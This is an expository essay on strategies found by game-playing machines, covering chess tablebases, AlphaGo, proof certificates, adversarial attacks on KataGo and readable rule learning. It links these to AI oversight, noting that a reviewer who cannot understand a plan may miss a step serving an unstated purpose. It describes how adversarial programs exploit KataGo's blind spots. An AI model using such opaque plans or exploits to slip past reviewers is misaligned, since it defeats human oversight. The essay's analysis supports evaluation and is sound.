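# Machine strategies that people have not yet found and machine strategies that people cannot follow

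## How machines find moves that no person would play

A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every situation that can arise. Computers have worked out strategies since at least 1970, when Thomas Ströhlein completely solved several small chess endings in his doctoral thesis. Some machine-made strategies puzzle experts for a while and then become ordinary knowledge. Others can be checked step by step, but nobody can explain why the steps work. Board games provide the clearest examples of both kinds because their rules are exact and everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

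One example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. On 10 March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, won its second game against the South Korean professional Lee Sedol. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) noted creative moves that surprised the commentators. The best known is move 37, which professionals at first thought was a mistake. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000.

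The other example is a chess position in which White has a king, a rook and a knight, and Black has a king and two knights. White can force checkmate, but against the best defence it takes 262 moves. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) reports that White must start by moving the king to e6, because every other move lets Black draw, and that eleven of White's first fourteen moves are the only ones that preserve the win. No chess player has explained the point of these moves.

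The chess win came from a calculation that starts at checkmate and works backward through every possible position. AlphaGo instead searched forward from the position on the board, using trained networks to choose a small sample of the possible continuations.

### Building a tablebase backward from checkmate

A tablebase lists the result and best moves for every chess position with a given set of pieces. Ken Thompson, who built some of the first tablebases at Bell Laboratories, explained the method to the chess journalist Frederic Friedel in the early 1980s. Friedel described it in *How God plays chess* (2018).

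The program first lists every legal position with the chosen pieces and marks with a 0 each one in which the side to move is in checkmate. Then it takes back one move from each of those and marks the resulting positions with a 1, because the player to move there can give mate at once. Next, it takes back a move by the losing side and marks the resulting position with a 2 only if *every* legal move from it leads to a position that already has a mark, so the loser has no escape. The program repeats these two steps until a pass adds no new marks. Any position still without a mark is a draw, since neither player can force mate from it.

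Each mark is a number of half-moves, or single turns by one player. When the winner is to move, a position's mark is one more than the lowest mark among the lost positions that the winner can leave for the opponent. When the loser is to move, it is one more than the highest mark that the loser can reach, because the loser delays as long as possible.

King and rook against king is small enough to follow by hand. Letters name the columns of the board and numbers the rows.

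| Mark | White king | White rook | Black king | To move | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b6 | c8 | a8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 1 | b6 | c1 | a8 | White | Rook to c8 mates |
| 2 | b6 | c1 | b8 | Black | The only legal move, king to a8, leads to mark 1 |
| 3 | a6 | c1 | b8 | White | No move mates at once, but king to b6 leads to mark 2 |
| 4 | a6 | c1 | a8 | Black | The only legal move, king to b8, leads to mark 3 |

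The program fills in these rows from the top down. A player whose position is in the last row moves up through them, and the game ends after four half-moves.

*Chess Endgame Database for White King and Rook against Black King (KRK)* (Bain and van Hoff, 1994) covers the whole ending and gives the counts for Black to move. Of 28,056 positions, 27 are checkmates, 78 are lost in one move and 246 in two. The largest group, 4,553 positions, is lost in fourteen moves, and the longest wins, from 390 positions, take sixteen. The remaining 2,796 are draws, where Black can capture the rook or has no legal move without being in check. The total is small because mirror images and rotations of the board count as one position. A tablebase is a proof only if the program that built it had no bugs, and this file comes with a warning that its correctness is not guaranteed, although its counts match those of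 an earlier table.

Each extra piece multiplies the work of building an endgame table by roughly sixty, because it can stand on about sixty free squares. Thompson's table for queen against rook held 1.9 million positions and took half a day to compute on a mainframe. Its longest win was 31 moves. For the six-piece ending with the 262-move win, ChessBase gives 17,823,400,766 positions with White to move. In *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, Stiller (1996) described how he spread such calculations over many processors, with a set of positions that nearly filled the machine's memory. He reported a win of 243 moves, counting up to the capture that turns the ending into a simpler one. Thompson and Peter Karrer later counted from the same position to mate and got 262.

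That record has since been broken. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports a seven-piece ending that takes 549 moves to mate. It also reports that Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist, had found a 584-move win in an eight-piece ending without pawns, counting moves only until the material changes.

The rule for playing a won position from the table is simple. The player looks up every position that one move can reach and picks the one that is lost for the opponent with the shortest distance to mate. Anyone with the table could follow this rule. But the construction never used ideas such as "drive the king to the edge" or "keep the knights apart", so people cannot read such ideas out of the table, which holds distances to mate. As a result, in a drawn position Thompson's program would swap its queen for a rook, because the game was still a draw after the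 swap.

### Proposing, judging and searching in self-play

Go is too large a game for anyone to build a tablebase for it. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* estimates that a player has about 250 possible moves per turn over about 150 turns, which makes around 10^360 possible games, compared with about 10^123 for chess. Chess tablebases for up to seven pieces cover about 5 × 10^14 positions, according to Friedel. A Go program has to choose well which tiny part of the possibilities to examine.

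The 2016 version of AlphaGo chose its moves by combining two neural networks with *search*, which means using computation to examine possible continuations before choosing an action. A *policy network* proposed moves without looking ahead, which reduced the number of moves to consider at each turn. A *value network* estimated how likely a position was to end in a win, so the program did not have to follow every line to the end of the game. AlphaGo tried promising continuations many times and focused increasingly on those that came out well.

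DeepMind trained the program in three stages. It first showed the policy network 30 million positions from 160,000 recorded games and adjusted the network's connections until it could predict the human player's move well. The network then improved through *self-play*, playing against copies of itself with wins as the reward. Finally, DeepMind trained the value network on 30 million positions from the program's own games.

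From what it had learned of human play, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play move 37. A program that only imitated people would have rejected the move at that point. AlphaGo searched further, found that the move led to good positions, and played it.

In the 2016 system this correction mostly helped with the move at hand. DeepMind's successors, AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and then AlphaZero, fed it back into training, and they started from the rules alone, with no human games. One network supplies both the proposals and the value estimate. For each candidate move the search keeps a score:

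average value so far + *c* × *P* × √*N* ÷ (1 + *n*)

Here *P* is the probability that the network gives the move, *N* is the number of times the search has looked at the position, *n* is the number of times it has looked at this move, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Each time the search looks at the position, it takes the move with the highest score.

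Suppose that the network gives one move, the favourite, 70 percent and another, the outsider, 1 percent. After 400 looks, the search has looked at the favourite 300 times and never at the outsider. With *c* at 1, the second term is about 0.05 for the favourite and 0.20 for the outsider. The search will look at the outsider next unless the favourite's value is more than 0.15 higher. If the result is good, the outsider's average value rises and the search looks at it more often. By the end, the outsider may have received 80 percent of the looks.

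The training step then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the final share of the search each move received, and its value estimate is closer to the actual result of the game. The next time, the network immediately proposes the move it had previously rated as unlikely. The search starts from this better guess and can correct it again. Over millions of games, the system can end up playing very differently from any person, though no step is designed to make it original.

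A tablebase mark accounts for every possible reply. A self-play system makes an estimate from a sample, which can be wrong even when the program has no bug. The self-play system is also harder to inspect. Scientific American contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997: programmers hand-wrote Deep Blue's rules for scoring a position, while AlphaGo's knowledge is stored in the numerical weights of its networks.

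Some of the strangeness of machine play is easy to explain. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 90 percent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 percent chance of winning by fifty. Few people play like that. Someone who knows the objective will find many of its apparently timid moves reasonable, even without access to the weights.

### Undiscovered, unfollowable and learned by practice

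Surprise is therefore a poor guide to whether people can understand a strategy. In the fourth game of the same match, Lee Sedol won with his move 78, and Google also put the chance of a person playing that move at 1 in 10,000. This figure measures how much a move differs from what people usually play, not whether a person could find it or understand it afterwards.

An *undiscovered strategy* is one that people had not found but can understand and use once someone shows or explains it. An *unfollowable strategy* is one whose steps people can check but which nobody has managed to explain, or to reproduce without the machine. A strategy *learned by practice* falls between the two, because people come to use it through repeated feedback although nobody can put the reason into words. Go players used many such strategies long before computers played the game well. They speak of "light" and "heavy"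 groups of stones and of *aji*, a group's latent possibilities, and they respond to these partly without being aware of it. Programmers found such notions much harder to write down than the rules of the game.

A test could distinguish strategies that people have not yet found from those they cannot follow. A person trained in the machine's strategy plays unfamiliar positions without the machine's help. If she plays them well, she explains the method to a second person, who takes the same test. If both succeed, the strategy was only undiscovered. If she succeeds but her explanation helps nobody else, she has learned the strategy by practice. If no trained person can play the positions well, then as far as anyone knows, people cannot follow the strategy.

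The positions have to be new, because a memorised line covers only one of the situations that a strategy covers. A player could memorise all 262 moves of the long chess win and still not know how to continue once Black played a different move. Nearly any such move would be a mistake (every alternative on the first move shortens the game by at least 143 moves), but White would still have to find a new set of exact moves to exploit it.

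Whether people can follow a strategy also depends on who is trying, what explanation they get and how much time they have. In the ending of queen against rook, Walter Browne, three times champion of the United States, could not win one of the hardest positions against Thompson's table within fifty moves. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov also failed, in a hurried attempt in a press room. Then Friedel tried the ending on a 14-year-old guest, Peter Leko, who was sure that he could win it and could not. Leko worked it out in his head that night in bed, and at breakfast he beat the computer with flawless play. He was talented and had a night to think, but nobody had explained anything to him. This is only one anecdote, but it is enough to show that the failure of grandmasters is a weak reason for calling a strategy unfollowable. Their failure shows only that attempts up to some date did not work, and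 later ones may go better. Even ChessBase, which was pessimistic about the 262-move win, allowed that a few decades of intense work might be enough.

These distinctions matter to a safety reviewer because a person who approves a plan normally relies on understanding it. Someone who knows why a plan works knows what it depends on, and will notice when one of those things has changed. In the 262-move position, with Black's king on the neighbouring square a1 instead of b1, the win takes 121 moves, and with the king on a2, b2 or c1 there is no win. A reviewer who knew only that the plan worked from b1 would have no warning of this. In chess the table covers the neighbouring positions as well, but plans for a power grid or a laboratory seldom come with such a table. Understanding a plan also lets a reviewer see what each step is for, and so catch a step that serves an unstated purpose.

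An undiscovered strategy takes a reviewer time to understand, and somebody has to explain it to her first. If she has learned a strategy by practice, she may reliably sense when it goes wrong but be unable to write down a reason that a colleague could examine. She cannot base her approval of an unfollowable strategy on understanding, so in practice she has to rely on evidence that it works.

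## Checking that a strategy works before asking why

Evidence that a strategy works can be very strong even when nobody knows why. For a chess tablebase, the evidence can amount to a proof, and anyone with the table can check a single entry by hand.

### Checking one entry against its neighbours

In the rook-ending position marked 3, White has a king on a6 and a rook on c1, Black has a king on b8, and White is to move. If White moves the king to b6, the table marks the new position 2, a loss for Black. This one move is enough to show that White wins within three half-moves. To show that White has no faster win, the checker tries the other sixteen legal moves and confirms that none gives mate at once. When Black is to move, the checker has to look up every legal reply, and each one must lead to a win for White with a lower mark.

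The computer scientist Joe Hurd, in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, turned this rule into an exact definition. It builds up sets of positions, counting White's moves instead of half-moves:

- *L*₀ holds the positions in which Black is in checkmate.
- *W*ₙ holds the positions with White to move in which at least one White move leads into *L*ₙ.
- *L*ₙ₊₁ holds everything in *L*ₙ, and also the positions in which Black has a legal move and every legal move leads into *W*ₙ.

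The definition includes the words "has a legal move" to exclude stalemate. If Black has no legal moves, it is trivially true that every Black move loses, so without those words a stalemate would count as a win for White.

The first move of the 262-move win is nearly as easy to check. The checker moves White's king to e6 and sees that the table lists the new position as a loss for Black in one fewer half-move. A king, a rook and a knight have at most 30 moves in total, so even confirming that no other move is quicker takes only a few minutes. The checker then knows that the table supports king to e6 but still has no idea what purpose the move serves, because each mark in the table is justified only by other marks.

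### Why the proof of a win is a set of positions

Checking one entry proves it correct only if the neighbouring entries are correct. Those depend on their own neighbours, and so on back to checkmate, so a complete proof has to cover the whole chain.

Such a proof can be written as a tree, with White's move, every Black reply, and White's answer to each, but the tree grows quickly. If Black has five replies each turn, ten moves give 5^10 = 9,765,625 lines. The longest wins in the rook ending take sixteen moves, which would give 5^16, or about 153 billion. Yet that ending has only 28,056 positions with Black to move. The tree is so much larger because it repeats the same positions whenever different orders of moves lead to them.

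So a checker works through a *closed set* of positions instead. The set is closed if White's chosen move from any position in it either gives mate or leads, after any Black reply, to another position in the set. Each position also needs a number that falls as the game goes on. Otherwise White could shuffle between won positions without ever giving mate. Programmers prove in much the same way that a loop will finish, by finding a quantity that shrinks on every pass.

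A closed set without the countdown still proves that a player can avoid losing. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* (2023), a programmer's account of building tables with machine-checked proofs, defines a draw in a similar way, because a drawn game may repeat positions forever and never reach a final position to count back from.

### Short and long certificates

A *certificate* is evidence that lets a checker confirm a result with far less work than finding it took. A completed sudoku is an example, since filling in the grid may take an hour and checking it takes a minute. Computer scientists call the class of problems NP when the time needed to check a solution grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem.

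A claim that a strategy wins a game is different, because it has to hold against everything the opponent might do. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied a version of chess with a board of any size and no rule that ends the game after fifty moves without progress. They proved that, in the worst case, the time needed to decide whether White can force a win grows exponentially with the size of the board. If every forced win in this game had a short certificate, NP would contain every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, which few researchers believe, although nobody has ruled it out.

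The theorem concerns the hardest positions on boards that keep growing, so it leaves open whether a particular win on an ordinary board has a simple reason. Fraenkel himself later argued that the enormous number of possible moves does not explain why chess seems hard. His example was nim, in which players take turns removing counters from heaps. Even a moderately sized game of nim has more possible moves than chess, yet it has a very easy winning strategy. A player writes the heap sizes in binary and always leaves an even number of ones in every column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the right move is to take two counters from the heap of 3. Any move from the resulting position leaves an odd number of ones in some column, and the next player can always make every column even again, which both proves that the strategy works and explains why.

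### A proof that nobody can read

Mathematics has a well-documented case in which we can check that a result is true without knowing why. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither group contains a triple. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot. Such a split is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included.

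The two lists of numbers prove the result for 7,824, and a computer can check them in a second. No pair of lists can show that a split is impossible, so 7,825 needed a different kind of proof. The researchers gave each number a true-or-false variable for its group and wrote two constraints for each triple, one to stop its three variables from all being true and one to stop them from all being false. One program divided the problem into a million cases by fixing the groups of certain numbers, then divided those into billions of smaller cases. Another program showed that none of the cases allowed a valid split and recorded its steps.

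Each step adds a constraint, and the checker confirms that adding it cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. In the simplest kind of step, the checker assumes that the new constraint is false and follows the consequences until some variable has to be both true and false. The last step is a contradiction, so the original problem had no solution.

The computation took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 processors, and the recorded proof filled almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate that lists only the cases, so anyone who downloads it needs about 13,000 processor hours to regenerate the steps and another 16,000 to check them. The total of 29,000 hours is not much less than the original solution took. The certificate's main benefit is that people have to trust only the checker and the 19-line program that turned the question into constraints,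 not the elaborate search programs.

Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this type as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. The computation did produce one piece of explanation. In every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot go in either group. Anyone with a pocket calculator can confirm that these are triples. But the only known reason why the four numbers must be split this way is the huge case analysis, and the researchers left open whether a human-readable proof exists.

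### Errors that a check can miss

All this assumes that the checker is sound and checks the right thing. Tablebases have a long history of failing in both ways.

In the 1980s the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie and his colleague Jean Hayes-Michie were using Thompson's table for queen against two bishops as an "oracle", a source of perfect answers. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), they wrote that the only known way to validate such a table was to compare it with another built from scratch. They set out to build one, but spent five months sorting out discrepancies that appeared when they moved their existing chess software to a new computer. At the end of 1988 the new table was still only planned.

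A paper by the endgame scholar John Roycroft, which Michie and Hayes-Michie attached to their report, shows why a second source is useful. In the ending of two bishops against a knight, Thompson's table put the longest win at 66 moves. An independent researcher supplied solutions of 66 and 67 moves, but the 67-move ones turned out to be faulty, which supported Thompson's figure. Hardly anyone could have told a bad 67-move line from a good 66-move line just by playing through it.

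The second source has to be independent of the first. Eugene Nalimov, whose tables became the standard ones, ran a consistency check on each table after generating it, and this caught some errors. But Hurd and Haworth point out in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* that the check shared 80 percent of its code with the generator. A wrong rule about legal moves in the shared code could produce a bad entry and also let it pass the check. Hurd and Haworth add that nobody had found an error in the tables that Nalimov released.

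Other tables did contain errors. One generator failed to record that a player was already in checkmate in certain very simple endings. Larger tables take their results after a capture from smaller ones, so the error spread from seven four-piece tables to 35 five-piece tables and then to many six-piece tables. A check confined to one ending cannot catch this kind of error. The checkers researcher Jonathan Schaeffer and his team compared their tables with an independent computation and found errors in both. Schaeffer also reported faults in processors, memory and disks.

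Even a correct table can mislead people who misunderstand its numbers. One of Thompson's tables was right only if every promoted pawn becomes a queen. Chess tables generally leave out castling. Some tables count moves to mate, and others count moves to the next capture or pawn move. A program that mistakes one count for the other may fail to take an undefended piece. At the 2002 world championship for checkers programs, one entrant read a correct table with faulty code, lost a game it should have drawn and dropped out of contention for the title.

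Hurd solved this by including the laws of chess in the check. He translated them, apart from pawns and castling, into about 60 logical definitions, which a person can compare with the official rulebook line by line. He then used a theorem prover, the kind of software that now also checks mathematical proofs found by AI systems, to show that the tables follow from those definitions. The method worked for all endings with up to four pieces and no pawns. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* describes a different method with the same goal, and says that it would probably not be feasible beyond four pieces either. The six-piece ending with the 262-move win is outside this range, so confidence in it rests on tests and comparisons between programs.

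### A winning record is not a proof

Go has no tablebase for the full game, so people judge Go programs by their results. The program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and a later program, KataGo, beat ELF OpenGo. With 95 percent confidence, 20 straight wins rule out only a loss rate above about 14 percent, and only against opponents of the same kind.

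In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained against weaker versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones.

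The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo's own. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and ran the attack again. The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, more than it needs to beat the best human players, the adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7 percent. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 percent.

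The adversary is bad enough at Go that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to beat KataGo and other top programs without a computer's help. The attack was therefore a strategy that people had not yet found, and not a very difficult one. The defense against it is also easy to explain to a novice.

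Such a simple weakness could survive in a program that had played millions of games because self-play mainly teaches a program to handle the replies that a copy of itself tends to make. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play settle on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training had not reached that point. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have removed the weaknesses that are easy to find. The ring was apparently hard for KataGo to find by playing itself, even though a person could exploit it easily.

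Anyone can verify that a program is beatable by replaying a single game it lost, but no number of wins proves that it is unbeatable. A tester can at most report how hard someone tried to beat the program and failed, for example by stating how much computation the attempt used.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of measure to test three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who started a small share of the self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, which used 8 percent as much compute as the defence, the adversary won 92 percent of games with a slight variation on the old method. Another adversary found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally capture one in return.

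For the second defence, the researchers trained an adversary and KataGo against each other in nine rounds. KataGo learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against each adversary it had trained against, but it still lost to new ones.

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary | KataGo's looks per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 91% (two-stone trick) | 512 |
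| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 56% (ring) | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 42% (ring) | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against an adversary trained separately | 81% (ring) | 512 |

The defences helped. The win rates at 65,536 looks are well below the original attack's, and the separately trained adversary became much less effective when KataGo searched more. Even so, training that adversary took less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defended program. People find the new rings much like the old ones and no harder to deal with. KataGo had learned to handle the examples in its training without learning the general point that a ring of stones can be captured.

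The third defence replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a transformer, the type behind most language models. The ring attack beat that program too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes from self-play itself. A program that trains only against itself may seldom reach the positions it misjudges, because its opponent judges positions in the same way.

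## Looking for a shorter description of the strategy

The point that KataGo missed about rings of stones fits in one sentence. A page of rules may give the same moves as a table with millions of entries, but a person can learn only the page. Whether people can follow a strategy therefore depends largely on whether it has a description short enough for a person to learn.

### The human window

In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) set the goal that people should be able to understand what a machine has learned, in addition to the usual goals of making machine learning more accurate, cheaper or faster. He used the term *human window* for the range of rules that fit both human memory and calculating speed.

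The chess ending of queen against rook shows where this range lies. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, describe four kinds of program that could play it.

| Program | What it stores | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | A best move for each of about 4 million positions | One lookup |
| Rules for moves | Features shared by the positions that need the same move | Tests for those features |
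| Rules for goals | Features that show which smaller goal to aim for, such as driving the king to the edge | A short search for a way to reach the goal |
| Full search | The rules of chess | Every line of play to the end |

(Friedel gave 1.9 million positions for this ending. The larger figure may count each position twice, once for each side to move.)

A person could play by looking up moves in a printed copy of the full table, but nobody could memorise it. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, cites an estimate that a grandmaster knows some 50,000 chess patterns. The table for this one ending has 80 times as many entries. With full search, a person can read the rules of chess and check that a program states them correctly, but cannot work through every line of a 31-move win. The human window lies between the two, where the rules are few enough to remember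 and each takes little calculation.

Van Emden and Vellino also argue that cost favours the middle of the range. If shops sold arbitrarily weak computers, the cheapest one able to play this ending would run one of the two middle programs, because each extreme wastes either memory or calculation. People make a similar argument about neural networks of limited size. But as van Emden and Vellino concede, even the cheapest real computer has room for the whole table, so nobody has to find the concepts to save money.

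Michie had practical reasons to care about this. In the 1970s the steel company Hoogovens gave a computer control of a rolling mill, in which a hot slab passes through a series of rollers at increasing speeds. The results were disappointing, so the company kept human operators to supervise the computer and override it. The operators could not understand what it was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well, and after they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they were needed.

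### One ending with a compact rule and one without

In the ending of king and pawn against king, White tries to turn the pawn into a queen and Black tries to stop it. An early table for this ending had 98,304 entries (24 × 64 × 64), because it allowed 24 squares for the pawn, counting mirror images once, and 64 for each king.

Bramer (1977), in *Representation of Knowledge for Chess Endgames*, replaced the table with 19 classes of position. His program classifies the position that each legal move would produce and chooses the move that leads to the most valuable class. A simple formula decides between positions in the same class. Bramer wanted rules that a chess player would find natural, and he corrected them by hand through several versions. Pawns on the edge of the board caused many of the errors. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, describes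 the strategy as optimal, so the short description plays this ending as well as the table does.

Rook against knight went much worse. The computer scientist Ivan Bratko wrote rules for the side with the knight, which is trying to draw, but his first two versions contained errors. Niblett built a complete table to check the rules and found that even chess masters have trouble playing this ending correctly. He concluded that any attempt to write correct rules in this form produced a system that was hard to modify and understand, even though people had written all the rules.

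Niblett also separates two demands that a table combines. A strategy is *correct* if it never gives away a win or a draw, and *optimal* if it also wins as quickly as possible. He reports that people almost never play even simple endings optimally, so a search for a rule that people can use should start by requiring only correctness. A won position usually allows many correct strategies, and only one of them needs to have a short description.

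### Connect Four, solved twice in one month

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces into a vertical board with seven columns and six rows. Each piece falls to the lowest free square in its column, and the first player to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. The game has 4,531,985,219,092 possible positions (Tromp, *John's Connect Four Playground*).

James Allen announced on 1 October 1988 that the first player can always win Connect Four, after a brute-force program had checked about 6 billion positions. Victor Allis, who had worked independently and used a very different method, announced the same result 15 days later. In *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, Allis (1988) started from nine strategic rules and proved each one correct.

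Several of the rules depend on who gets which rows. If the second player always answers in the column where the first player has just moved, the first player gets the odd rows, counting from the bottom, and the second player gets the even ones. On the standard board this would fail as an opening strategy, because the first player would take the whole bottom row. But on a board with six columns and any even number of rows, the second player can always draw with a small change:

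- If the first player plays in column 1, 2, 5 or 6, answer in the same column.
- The first time the first player plays in column 3 or 4, answer in the other one. After that, answer in the same column, or in the other middle column if the first is full.

A short proof shows that this strategy stops the first player from getting four in a row. The second player ends up with every even-row square in the four outer columns and at least one of the two middle squares in every odd row. A horizontal four always includes both middle squares and at least one outer square, so the first player cannot complete one in any row. A diagonal four includes squares in columns 1 and 2, in columns 5 and 6, or in columns 2 and 5. One square of each pair is in an even row, so the second player has it. The first player cannot complete a vertical four because the second player keeps playing on top of the first player's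 pieces.

A person can learn this strategy in a few minutes and see why it works. Allis found it by reading the output of his program, VICTOR, which had proved draws on boards with six columns and six or eight rows. Each proof was a list of rules applied to particular squares. Allis looked into why the proofs worked and found the general pattern, which had been undiscovered until then.

The standard board was harder. For each position, VICTOR lists the fours that one player could still complete and looks for a compatible set of rules that stops all of them. This alone showed that the second player can draw if the first player starts anywhere except the middle column. The nine rules could not determine the result after a start in the middle, so Allis added search. Computing the four winning variations took about 350 hours and produced a database of about half a million positions. VICTOR can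 win every game using that database and its rules, and it takes at most a few seconds per move.

Intuition was unreliable for the part that needed search. Two expert players had felt that the second player could at least draw. In one variation, Allis replaced the program's suggested move with one that looked better to him, but a long search showed that his move let the opponent draw.

Allen solved the game by brute force, but he also explained it to human players. In *Expert Play in Connect-Four*, Allen (1990) teaches the same ideas about odd and even rows, along with opening lines to memorise. He warns that it is hard for a human to win every time. In one of his model games, nearly every one of the first player's first 15 moves is the only one that keeps the win. So the general ideas fit the human window, but a player who relies on them alone will sometimes miss the one winning move.

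A newer solution, WeakC4, seems to have a much shorter description. Random Chaos' *Connect 4 Weakly Solved in 150KB With Zero Runtime Search* reports that it guarantees the first player's win from about 150 kilobytes of data, roughly as much as a booklet of 25,000 words. Tromp can encode a position in 49 bits, so Allis's half a million positions would take about 3 megabytes, 20 times as much as WeakC4. In the online discussion *Optimal Strategy for Connect 4*, Tromp wrote that the new solution generalises and streamlines the kind of rules that Allis used. Another commenter said that its author had memorised some of the positions with flash cards. That account is second-hand and doesn't show how well the author plays, but memorising part of such a solution is at least conceivable.

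These programs put numbers on the trade-off that van Emden and Vellino could only sketch:

| Solution | Stored data | Work for each move |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 14 terabytes, uncompressed | One lookup |
| Allis | About half a million positions, plus nine rules | A few seconds at most |
| WeakC4 | About 150 kilobytes | Matching rules, with no search |
| Tromp | 12 kilobytes, compressed | Search, usually for seconds |

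The comparison is not quite fair, because the full table and Tromp's program handle every position, while the other two only guarantee that the first player wins. Still, the smallest program is not the easiest for a person to use, because it makes up for its small size with calculation that no person could do.

### Learning rules from a table

Allis wrote his nine rules himself. In the late 1970s Ross Quinlan tried to have a program called ID3 produce rules instead. His test case was rook against knight, the ending that Bratko's handwritten rules later failed to handle.

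ID3 needs a list of features, such as whether one piece attacks another, and a set of positions with known results. It splits the set on the feature that best separates the won positions from the rest, then splits each part the same way until every part contains only one kind of result. The finished rule is a *decision tree*, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result.

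To choose a feature, ID3 measures how uncertain the result is. If a share *p* of the positions in a group is won, the uncertainty in bits is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

If four of eight positions are won, the uncertainty about whether a position is won is 1 bit. One feature splits the positions into two groups of four, with three wins in one group and one in the other. Each group still has an uncertainty of 0.81 bits, so the feature removes 0.19 bits. A second feature puts all four wins in one group and removes the whole bit, so ID3 tests that feature first.

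Quinlan's program built a tree from a small sample of positions, tested it on the rest, added some of the positions it got wrong to the sample, and built a new tree. A tree that agrees with the whole table is as reliable as the table. Rules learned from examples are normally guesses about new cases, but as Shapiro points out, when the examples include every possible case, the rule replaces them in a more compact form.

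The trees were also fast. By Shapiro's account, Quinlan's 1983 rules ran five times as efficiently as the best rules people had written. But chess experts could not understand them. ID3 picks whichever feature best separates the remaining positions, whether or not testing it at that point makes sense to a chess player. A single idea, such as a trapped knight, can be scattered across many branches.

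Shapiro's answer was *structured induction*, in which a chess expert first divides the main question into smaller ones, and divides those again, until each needs only a small tree. ID3 then builds the trees from the expert's examples. This suits experts, who often cannot explain their decisions but can easily produce instructive cases.

His harder test was an ending in which White has a pawn one step from becoming a queen and Black has a rook. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied examples. The solution has nine small trees on four levels. The questions in them include whether White can safely capture the rook and whether Black threatens a skewer, an attack that forces the king to move and exposes something behind it. The program could also print the reasons for its verdict on a position. International masters find these positions difficult to judge, but the structured rule judged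 all of them correctly.

Shapiro grew 50 trees for the same ending without dividing the problem, and they were all correct too. So we can't tell from a rule's accuracy whether people will understand it. To produce the readable version, a person who already had useful concepts for the ending had to do extra work, and it is unclear where such concepts would come from in a field without experts.

Shapiro's trees also don't give a complete strategy, because they determine whether White can win but not which move to play. A player could use them to check every move and choose one that keeps the win, but would still need a countdown like the one in a proof of a win.

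Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko later worked on a whole plan for the difficult checkmate with a bishop and a knight. They too used an expert, who explained positions that the learned rules handled badly, and the program used those explanations when it learned again. This produced a series of goals that a player can reach by looking only a few moves ahead, which they turned into instructions for teaching the ending.

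### Rules that help people and rules that get in their way

An expert may find a rule readable but still be unable to use it. Michie therefore proposed a stricter standard that he called *ultra-strong* machine learning, in which the machine must teach people what it has learned and they must do better at the task as a result.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested this in 2018 with rules that a program had learned and written in formal logic. Their participants could not find the rule from examples alone, but they could follow it correctly once they saw the program's definition. The researchers also found that difficulty depended on more than a rule's length. People had more trouble when a rule relied on an intermediate concept that had no meaningful name.

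In 2021 Lun Ai and colleagues found that an explanation can also do harm. They taught people simple two-player games, with or without machine-learned rules to help them. The rules helped when they stayed within two limits, one on how complex they were to learn and one on how much work they took to apply. People given rules outside those limits did worse than people who learned without help. The two limits closely resemble the sides of Michie's window. The experiments used small tasks, so they show that the window matters but give little idea of how large it is for a trained specialist with months to study.

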